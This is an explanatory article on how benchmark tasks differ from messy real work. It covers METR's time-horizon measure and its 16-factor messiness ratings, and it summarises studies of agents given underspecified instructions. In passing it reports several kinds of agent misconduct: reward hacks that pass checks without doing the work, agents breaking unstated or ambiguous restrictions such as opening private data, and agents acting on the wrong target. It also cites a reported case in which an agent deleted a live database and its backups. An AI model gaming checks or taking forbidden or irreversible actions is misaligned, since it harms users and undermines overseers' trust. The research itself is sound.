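# Task messiness and the gap between AI benchmark tasks and real-world work

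## What benchmark tasks measure and what they leave out

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can read files, run a program, look at the error message, change the program and run it again. Evaluators test agents mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set way of scoring the results. In late 2026 the best agents pass benchmark tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but they do worse on much ordinary work that would take that person the same time or less. Messiness is the usual word for the ways real work differs from benchmark tasks, such as unclear goals, missing feedback, other people and changing conditions.

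The designer of a benchmark task writes instructions, prepares a closed environment (usually a virtual computer with the necessary files and software) and writes a program that checks what the agent leaves behind. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and returns the result of each step to it. The run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text processed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and produced the best-known figures on this subject, runs each agent six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent passed the check without doing the work.

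Test-based scoring means marking work by running automatic checks. It is inexpensive and consistent, and anyone with the files can repeat it. But such a benchmark can only include tasks that somebody can write a check for, which rules out a good deal of work.

### The time horizon

A score of 60% on a benchmark means little to someone who has not read the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a more intuitive measure, the time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%.

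The METR team assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, from a collection named HCAST, were varied software tasks that ran from a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven, from RE-Bench, were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. People attempted most of the tasks, and the times of the successful attempts gave each task its length. Agents then attempted them too, and for each agent the team fitted this curve:

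log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and p is the agent's chance of success. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are zero when success and failure are equally likely. This happens when t equals h, so h is called the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms of t and h are base 2, β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles.

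An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6 has a 35% chance of success on a four-hour task, since the log-odds are 0.6 × (1 − 2) = −0.6. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

| Human time for the task | Odds of failure | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.55 to 1 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1.8 to 1 | 35% |
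| 8 hours | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |

Because the slope is gentle, this agent has a fair chance on tasks well beyond its horizon, but it also fails almost a quarter of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its horizon, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 36 seconds, but that extrapolation is too uncertain to rely on. One of the paper's main authors later estimated in a METR note that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. High reliability matters for delegation because some work, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better.

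The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can keep working by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

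### Current horizons, and how far to trust them

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the best models' horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months.

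The trend is more reliable than any single measurement on it, mostly because the human completion times behind the measurements are uncertain. In the version of the suite that METR released in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, but people had been timed on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 12 hours on that suite, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and warned against taking the number literally. By May 2026, METR stated on its own page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The harder tasks in the November update allow longer measurements, but according to Faisal their human times are again mostly estimates.

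*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to test how much inaccurate human completion times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon, a full work week, into 17 or 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

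The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models. The standard curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4 models had horizons of about four minutes on the revised suite, so some of the rapid growth between them and the one-hour models of early 2025 may come from crossing this range.

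### Whose two hours?

The people behind the human times are contractors: skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended a university in the world's top 100. For the original paper they and others made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The ordinary average would run about 25% higher, and the method ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting those raises horizons by 28 to 47%.)

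These contractors had no history with the project. METR considers this fair because the agent has none either, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. In one small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour benchmark task would take someone who knew the project 7 to 24 minutes. Agents in that experiment did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times and worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

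By METR's interpretation, an agent with a time horizon of about a work week is comparable to a capable newcomer with clear instructions. That doesn't necessarily mean it can take over an experienced employee's week.

### How the tasks differ from work

METR is frank about the rest of the gap, both on its standing page and in the author's note. Its tasks differ from jobs in several ways:

- They need no background. Real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and tacit context, the knowledge that people hold in their heads and have not written down.
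- They have clear goals that a program can score. Most jobs include measures of success that no algorithm can apply.
- Nobody else is involved. None of the tasks contains any back-and-forth with a person, so there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.
- Nearly all of them concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. With the same method, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.
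- Designers mostly choose tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in a year or two, and that choice can bias the sample.

AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success on problems with checkable answers, so any task a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise. The note for METR acknowledges that a gradable benchmark will therefore tend to overstate models' abilities unless its makers can build more realistic exercises than the companies do, "which is hard". As summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review made the same connection and treated it as an open question how far gains on checkable work carry over to work where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

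Some early evidence suggests that these omissions matter. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Length may also be a poor measure of difficulty in some cases. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, a reasonable proxy for the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it. The METR author has no explanation for this.

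One benchmark task, for example, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. It takes people 56 minutes. The agent compares the examples, guesses the rules, writes the script and tests it against the examples. Everything it needs is in one folder, and an automatic check grades the result.

Now suppose the same need arrives as a message from a colleague who writes, "The partner feed changed again and the import is choking on it, can you sort it before Thursday's run?" Someone has to find example files. "Again" implies an earlier fix, which may or may not be worth copying. "Sort it" might mean converting the data, changing the import, or asking the partner to change the feed back. The new code has to fit the conventions of the existing code, and somebody has to approve it. The partner might change the format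 once more on Wednesday. No automated test checks the result, so the team learns whether the fix works when the import runs on Thursday. A developer who wrote the last fix may settle all this in ten minutes because they already know most of what the message leaves out. An agent lacks that knowledge, so it finds these questions harder than writing the script.

### Capability and productivity

Even a perfect benchmark would not show whether people finish their work sooner with AI. Researchers test this with randomized trials, including those with experienced software developers. They collect tasks that people need to do anyway and randomly decide, for each task or each person, whether AI is allowed. This spreads hard tasks and fast workers about evenly between the two conditions, so a consistent difference in average time is due to AI. The result is the change in task time, the percentage by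 which access to AI changes completion time, which is positive if people are slower with AI and negative if they are faster.

An agent that does well on a capability benchmark can still slow some people down in a trial, as an example with invented numbers shows. The agent with the two-hour horizon succeeds 65% of the time on a one-hour task. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes instructing it and checking its work, and does the whole task by hand if it fails. A newcomer who needs 60 minutes alone will spend 15 minutes plus 35% of 60, or 36 minutes on average, which is 40% less. A maintainer who needs only 12 minutes alone will spend 15 minutes plus 35% of 12, or about 19 minutes on average, which is 60% more.

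A time horizon alone doesn't show how much AI speeds up work. The METR author says one would first have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting for output, checking it and writing code by hand, which requires tool logs or screen recordings. Doubling the time horizon also would not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

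Trials are slow because they need real people doing real work, often over months. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the agent in a trial can be well behind the best one available by the time the results appear.

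## Rating tasks for messiness

METR's 2025 paper on time horizons contains the best-known attempt to measure messiness. Kwa and colleagues had read 63 failed runs by two models, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, and noticed that agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document describing the interface that the agents had to use. The agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the document only after an error. The team wanted to know whether such features lower an agent's success by more than the length of the task would predict.

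### Sixteen factors and a count

The team listed 16 properties that it expected to make real work systematically harder than benchmark tasks and to affect agents' performance. Two internal METR contractors and one researcher then labelled each property as present or absent in the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They did not rate the 66 single-step tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of properties present, from 0 to 16.

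Kwa and colleagues list the factors without grouping them, but they sort fairly naturally into five kinds.

| Kind | Factor | Present when |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and feedback | Not purely automatic scoring | Part of the scoring needs a person, or the instructions set rules that no program checks |
| | Non-explicit scoring description | The instructions leave out some of what counts, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
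| | Implicit generalizability required | An agent could meet the stated conditions and still produce something useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| | No provided verification mechanisms | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer, and checking takes real work |
| Costly mistakes | Resource limited | Success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot easily replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses |
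| | Not easily resettable | The agent cannot easily get back to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistake availability | A weaker professional in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work |
| Changing surroundings and other actors | Dynamic environment | Things that matter to the result change even if the agent does nothing |
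| | Difficult counterfactuals | The agent cannot easily tell whether it caused an effect or something else did |
| | Suboptimal behavior exploited | An opposing agent or program takes advantage of weaknesses |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate live with other agents or services, or run several live processes at once |
| Origin and unfamiliarity | Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem or represents a whole real task, and nobody has cut it down to something easier |
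| | Information seeking required | The agent must find out things it could not be expected to know |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |
| Changes to the agent itself | Self-modification required | The agent must alter part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement required | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

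Scaling Law Experiment, one of the eight-hour machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, shows how the count works. The agent must choose the best trade-off between model size and number of training steps for a large training run, and predict the resulting loss (a measure of the model's error). It may experiment only with runs that use less than a fiftieth as much computation. A program scores the loss that the chosen settings achieve, plus the error in the prediction.

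A strict rater would give the task a 3, counting only the factors that clearly apply. The agent can't do the large run, so it has no ready way to check its answer. It has to gather information by experiment. The limit on experiments is an unusual constraint that causes much of the difficulty.

A generous rater could go further. If the experiments draw on a fixed allowance, three more factors apply at once: a limited resource, no easy reset and the chance of an irreversible mistake. AI developers face this problem before large training runs, so the task arguably has a real-life source. If the agent must run several experiments in parallel to finish in time, that is real-time coordination. The same task now scores 8. (METR's own raters may have settled on either number or something in between.)

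The average messiness score across HCAST and RE-Bench was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Using the same definitions, Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

### What the scores predicted

Messy tasks tend to take people longer, and agents do worse on long tasks anyway, so the team had to control for length. For each HCAST task, they used the time-horizon curve to predict agents' success rate from the task's length, then subtracted this prediction from the rate agents achieved. They called the difference the excess success rate, which is negative when agents do worse than predicted. They then fitted a straight line relating the excess success rate to the messiness score.

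The slope was −0.081 per point and the R² was 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation between tasks that remains after allowing for length. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5.

Kwa and colleagues report that mean success falls by roughly 8.1% for each extra messiness point. It's unclear whether they mean percentage points, because they define excess success in one place as the observed success rate minus the predicted rate, and in another as that difference divided by the predicted rate. For example, agents might succeed half the time on one task. On an equally long task with three more messiness points, they would succeed about 26% of the time if the figure means percentage points, and about 38% if it means a share of the predicted rate.

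The time-horizon curve can convert this penalty into extra task length. For the illustrative agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a drop in success rate from 50% to 26% is equivalent to lengthening the task from two hours to nearly seven. A drop to 38% is equivalent to lengthening it to three and a half hours.

However, the line can't be extended to real jobs. A research paper has 6 to 12 more messiness points than the average task in the suite, which at 8.1 percentage points each means a loss of 47 to 96 percentage points. An agent that started at a 50% success rate would fall to 3% at best and below zero at worst. The team offered the straight line only as a rough indication of the size of the effect.

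They also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but the team found no sign that progress on them was slower or had plateaued, so the gap looked roughly constant over that period.

This evidence is thin because splitting 104 tasks by messiness and again by length leaves an average of about 26 tasks per group, and many of those belong to the same family of near-variants. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, acknowledged in a note for METR (2026) that there are too few data for some of the secondary and subset analyses. A large difference between the two trends would probably have shown up, but a moderate one might not have.

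### How far to trust the score

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan asked about these ratings in September 2025. Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, said the biggest challenge was subjectivity. One of his colleagues would call basically none of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all and the instructions tell the agent what to do. In real work, much of the difficulty is finding out what to do.

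Kwa and colleagues do not report how often their three raters agreed. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the choice of raters could matter. When several people graded the same code changes, grades from the code's maintainers correlated at 88–91%, but grades from contractors at only 50–60%.

Another weakness is that all factors have equal weight. An unusual constraint adds one point, and so does a need for the agent to make itself permanently more capable, which is surely much harder. Some factors also tend to occur together. In the scaling-law example, the fixed allowance for experiments could add three points by itself. An agent that improves itself will nearly always have to modify itself too, which adds two points. The total therefore depends partly on how many factors in the list describe the same difficulty.

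The link with length is harder to untangle. Messier tasks in the suite are longer, and very few short tasks have high scores. This affects the estimate in at least three ways:

- Length is measured in human time, so any mess that slows people down is already part of it. The penalty shows only how much *more* messiness hurts agents than it hurts people.
- The analysis allows for length first and then looks at messiness. Any difficulty that the two share therefore goes to length, which makes the messiness slope look smaller than it is.
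- METR bases task lengths only on successful human attempts, and on longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. Those tasks are probably harder than their listed lengths imply. Since they also tend to be messier, some of their extra difficulty may pass for a messiness effect, which makes the slope look larger.

The choice of factors probably inflates the slope too. The team had just watched models fail and picked properties they thought would trouble current models, so they call the list somewhat adversarially selected. They also warn that messiness scores would be a less reliable guide to models much older or newer than the ones they studied. The 8.1% figure describes models up to early 2025, so it is not a safe correction for models from late 2026.

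A task that seems messier to people can be easier for an AI agent. In one small experiment, researchers modified a task in which the agent searches a folder of papers for a fact. They gave the folders random numbers for names and the files meaningless names such as "my_file", and they made the question vaguer by no longer naming the report that held the answer. Most readers would call the new version messier, and it took people 53 minutes instead of 24. But o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50% over roughly a hundred runs. The original question included the name "AR report", so o1 often searched for that phrase. The file was called the "ARA report", so the search failed and o1 guessed. Without the misleading name, o1 searched more broadly and found the answer more often. This is only one task and an old model, but the experiment also exposes a gap in the rating system, since none of the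 16 factors clearly covers badly named files.

The biggest limitation is the narrow range of the tasks. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl objected that every task in the benchmark is precisely specified and can be checked by a program. The environment also rarely changes unless the agent acts on it, so several of the 16 factors must be absent from nearly every task. The data can't show how much those factors matter, so the measured slope must come mainly from the milder factors that do vary. The factors that most distinguish jobs from benchmarks, such as coordinating with others and scoring that needs human judgment, remain almost untested. The factors also leave out originality, because "novel situation" refers to an unusual constraint, not a need for new ideas.

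The 2025 ratings also cover only part of METR's current suite, which had grown to about 230 tasks in about 80 families by March 2026, according to METR (2026).

### Should the messy half have been the headline?

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Witkin used the messiness analysis to attack the METR paper's main result. No model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messiest half of the tasks. The paper presents the messiness factors as capturing differences between the benchmark and hard real-world tasks. Witkin therefore argued that the messiest half is the most realistic, and that there is a strong case for treating the graph for that half as METR's main finding. He added that a paper with that graph on the front would never have had the same impact.

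METR did not comment before the essay appeared, so its reasons have to come from other sources. In a note, Kwa emphasizes the long-run growth rate and when the trend reaches a one-month horizon, not any particular model's horizon. In the paper's calculation, which starts from o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, agents would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If every true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would be 4.8 years later. A constant messiness penalty works like the first kind of error, and the team saw similar growth in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks.

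Witkin also doubts that the growth rate is reliable. Around a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Of the 35 METR task families he could match to published contamination ratings, 21 had public solutions or public tasks. Such exposure would raise scores on some tasks but not others. He argues that specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but could save little time on the short ones. That would narrow the range of task lengths and make AI progress look slower.

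His proposed headline uses a bare success rate, which ignores task length. The messier tasks are also longer, so the 30% ceiling reflects both messiness and length. On the messier tasks that take under an hour, success rose by 40 points, so it must have reached at least 40%. A time horizon for the messier half would have addressed his complaint better, although with so few tasks its margin of error would have been huge. "Most realistic" is also a generous description of a half whose messiness scores probably run from about 3 to 8.

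Witkin has a stronger case about the level of the time horizon. Many people read "a two-hour horizon" as a statement about two hours of somebody's job, though the paper's own messiness result was a good reason not to. That result got much less attention than the trend line. Filan also told Rein that people seemed to talk about the messiness finding less.

In the comments at Transformer, a reader argued that the graph clearly contains some signal and that critics should write down specific predictions about where the trend will fail. Witkin answered that the graph should not change anyone's views at all. He accepted that AI is getting better at software engineering but thought the graph too noisy to show how fast. METR's later measurements continue the trend and show it speeding up, but they use much the same method, so they can't settle a dispute about that method.

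### Looking for better factors in 2026

Rein told Filan that METR was looking for other properties of tasks that would explain successes and failures. His best guess was that METR would keep using time horizons, perhaps with weightings or multiples for such properties. In 2026 a researcher using METR's task data and software tried to find properties that would explain the successes and failures of newer models.

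The researcher used GPT-5.4 rather than human raters, placing it inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the same tools an agent would have and asking it to grade the task on about 25 mostly yes-or-no factors. Some factors covered feedback, such as whether the agent could easily check its exact score or a good proxy for it. Others covered whether known approaches would be enough, whether the task called for a new idea, and whether it resembled the problems companies train models on. Still others covered how the work could be divided, such as whether a team could do it faster or a newcomer could easily take over halfway.

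Difficulty meant the gap between an agent's actual success rate on a task and the rate its time-horizon curve predicted, averaged over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). This is close to the 2025 excess success rate. The researcher then tested each factor in three ways:

1. how strongly it correlated with the gap
2. how much the average gap differed between tasks with and without it
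3. how well it predicted whether agents would do better or worse than expected

Before the full analysis, the researcher named three factors as the most promising. One covered tasks that take few resources to check and need no new ideas. Another covered tasks that have an obvious, well-known solution or that an agent can solve with familiar methods by "hill climbing", which means improving an answer in small steps while watching the score. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction to what was expected. Only one factor in a longer list, whether an agent could solve the task with known approaches, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of the three tests. The correction for testing many factors at once was strict, but few factors were significant even without it.

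The researcher called the approach unpromising and mostly blamed the method and the data. Some factors were vaguely defined, and yes-or-no answers lose detail. Spot checks of GPT-5.4's grades looked reasonable but were limited. The human completion times are noisy. A model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and some tasks rely on websites that have changed since people were timed on them.

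The 2026 analysis doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result. Kwa and colleagues added up 16 factors, while the 2026 analysis mostly tested factors one at a time, with different definitions and a different kind of rater. But both lists cover checking, resetting and novelty, and a large, simple effect of any of these on newer models should have been easier to find. One possible explanation is that the factors predict less well for later models, as Kwa and colleagues warned.

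The researcher still thinks that agents are much better at some tasks than others. Their best guess is that, within software, the most important factors are how close a task is to what models have practised in training and whether an agent can hill-climb towards the answer. They also suspect that the differences are much easier to see in work outside METR's suite.

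## Tasks with unclear or incomplete instructions

METR uses its messiness ratings to compare different tasks, which mixes the effect of unclear instructions with the effects of other differences between the tasks. Several teams have used a cleaner method since 2025. They take a task that agents can do, remove part of the instructions and run it again. The new task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave out information needed to do it as the requester wants.

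An agent with such a task first has to notice that the instructions are unclear or incomplete. It can then look up the answer, ask the requester or guess, and if it guesses, it should report what it assumed. Given the colleague's message about the partner feed, it would have to see that "sort it" has several readings, search the code's history for the last fix, ask about anything the search leaves unclear, and say at the end which reading it chose. Agents make mistakes at each of these steps.

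### AM-Bench

The broadest of these experiments, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), adapts 48 practical tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs. Each has one complete version and six underspecified variants, which makes 288 variants in all. In each variant, information about the goal (what to produce), the context (which files, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not touch) is either ambiguous or missing.

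In one task, the complete instructions are to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent is instead instructed to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the agent gets the file's location and some restrictions but isn't told what to do with the file.

A program marks each run separately for completion and compliance. Completion means that the agent produced the right result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it broke none of the task's restrictions, such as a ban on opening private account data. Success requires both. The program always marks against the complete version of the task, whatever instructions the agent received. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses (the software that runs the agent, also called scaffolds), with three attempts at every version and a five-minute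 limit, for 20,160 runs in all.

| Gap in the instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
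| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents mostly fail to finish tasks when the goal is unclear. Gaps in context also stop them finishing, and increase the amount of text they process the most. Agents processed 69% more text when the context was ambiguous than when the instructions were complete, probably because they had to search and compare possible sources. Unclear constraints hardly affect completion, but agents break the rules while doing the task.

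The 0% for missing constraints is partly due to the design, because the program grades agents on rules nobody gave them. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid opening protected profiles, and the description of the profile tool warns that it exposes private data. The version with missing constraints omits both the ban and the warning, and advises the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that takes this advice fails, and a careful human contractor might have failed too. The result for ambiguous constraints is more informative, with agents breaking the rules in 53% of runs across all 48 tasks. In the scheduling task, the ambiguous version still bans clearly secret material but describes the restricted tools as if they were part of submitting the work.

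Success with complete instructions was a poor guide to success without them.

| Model or harness | Success, complete instructions | Average success across the six gaps | Runs with a question, same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
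| Codex harness | 81.0% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| NanoBot harness | 79.9% | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| NullClaw harness | 76.1% | 19.9% | 26.6% |
| OpenClaw harness | 69.2% | 20.7% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models ranked highest when instructions were complete and lowest when they were not. Harnesses differed most in how often their agents asked questions, but this also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw. NanoBot had the lowest average success rate of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest of all 20 model-harness combinations, at 30.6%. A team choosing a harness would therefore have to test it with the model it plans to use.

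The absolute numbers warrant some caution. The time limit hurt slow models, and 17.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs on the underspecified versions timed out. The experiment also left out GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that the researchers used to polish their paper. Most importantly, nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked and waited counted as unfinished.

### Noticing the gap, or guessing

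Older models rarely asked clarifying questions unless they were firmly encouraged to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to condense 500 real software issues until important details were gone. It then gave agents either the full issue or the condensed one and recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions about 81% of the condensed issues. With firmer encouragement to check, it missed 9%, but it also asked needless questions about 24% of the complete issues. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, missing 18% and asking needlessly about 3% when told that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

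Prompting therefore helps some models but not others. Newer models vary just as much. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three benchmarks to create 285 variants, and gave models a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of runs on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on another.

Agents seem to notice vague wording less easily than missing information. In AM-Bench, they asked for clarification in 32% of runs when the goal was missing and in 13% when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues similarly found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could lead an agent to confidently make a wrong assumption, while deleting the phrase sometimes led it to ask a question.

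Agents that don't ask for clarification often guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways without changing the system or the correct action. When the instruction named one exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, meaning that it did what the user intended and nothing more. When the instruction said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, only 9% of such runs were safe, and in 75% the agent changed the wrong object. Unclear wording about the action did less harm, since an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do.

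The stakes barely affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the job on a contained system, and in 64.0% when it placed the job on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone. These were small or inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4), running without human approval of individual actions, so the rates don't carry over to supervised use. Ji and colleagues cite a real incident in 2026 at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups.

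Some agents stop without guessing or asking. Codex-5.1-mini, running in the OpenCode harness, ended 26% of its runs with only an analysis, a plan or a dry run, and asked a question in 10.5%. The same model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness, Codex. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex has a dedicated tool for asking, which makes it an obvious option. In AM-Bench, 112 of GLM-5.3's 141 runs in Codex with a missing goal ended unfinished but with no rule broken. The agent asked for help in 55 of these and stopped without asking in the other 57.

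### Looking the answer up

Often the missing information is somewhere within the agent's reach. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 437 tasks that involve searching the web, analysing data or combining several tools. The requests and files are deliberately imperfect. Some data need cleaning before analysis, some necessary facts are in files full of irrelevant material, and some search requests contain the kind of errors people make from memory, such as a partly wrong description of a Japanese animated series. The agents have a web browser, search, file tools and code execution, but no tool for asking the user questions.

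GPT-5 had the highest average score of the 15 models, all from 2025, at 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21%. These averages reflect both ordinary difficulty and the effect of imperfect inputs, so Xi and colleagues also ran subsets of the tasks with one imperfection cleaned up. Misremembered details lowered GPT-5's score from 48% to 41% and Gemini's from 28% to 25%. Burying facts in files lowered scores more, from 62% to 50% for GPT-5 and from 33% to 19% for Gemini.

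Agents often stopped searching too soon, which was the largest cause of failure in the web-search tasks, at 35%. In data analysis, the largest cause was misreading the instructions, at 27%. In one case, an agent had to clean a table of doctors per country using a method described in an accompanying document. Because it knew too little about the data, it removed every row with a missing value, which left one of the tables it needed empty.

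Searching first also leads to better questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they could not find there. They needed about four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder, which asked immediately, needed six to get a similar amount of information.

### How much questions recover

Asking clarifying questions can recover much of the performance lost to incomplete instructions, if someone answers them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed selected kinds of detail from software issues, such as error messages or steps for reproducing a fault. One model wrote questions before work began, GPT-5 answered as the user with access to the full issue, and a separate coding agent then attempted the fix. On 250 issues, the agent solved 41.6% with the full text and 22.4%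 with the reduced text. When GPT-5 also wrote the questions, the agent solved 35.6%, recovering 69% of the loss. With questions from a small model trained to ask good ones, it solved 36.8%, recovering 75% of the loss. The small model asked three questions per issue, while GPT-5 asked five.

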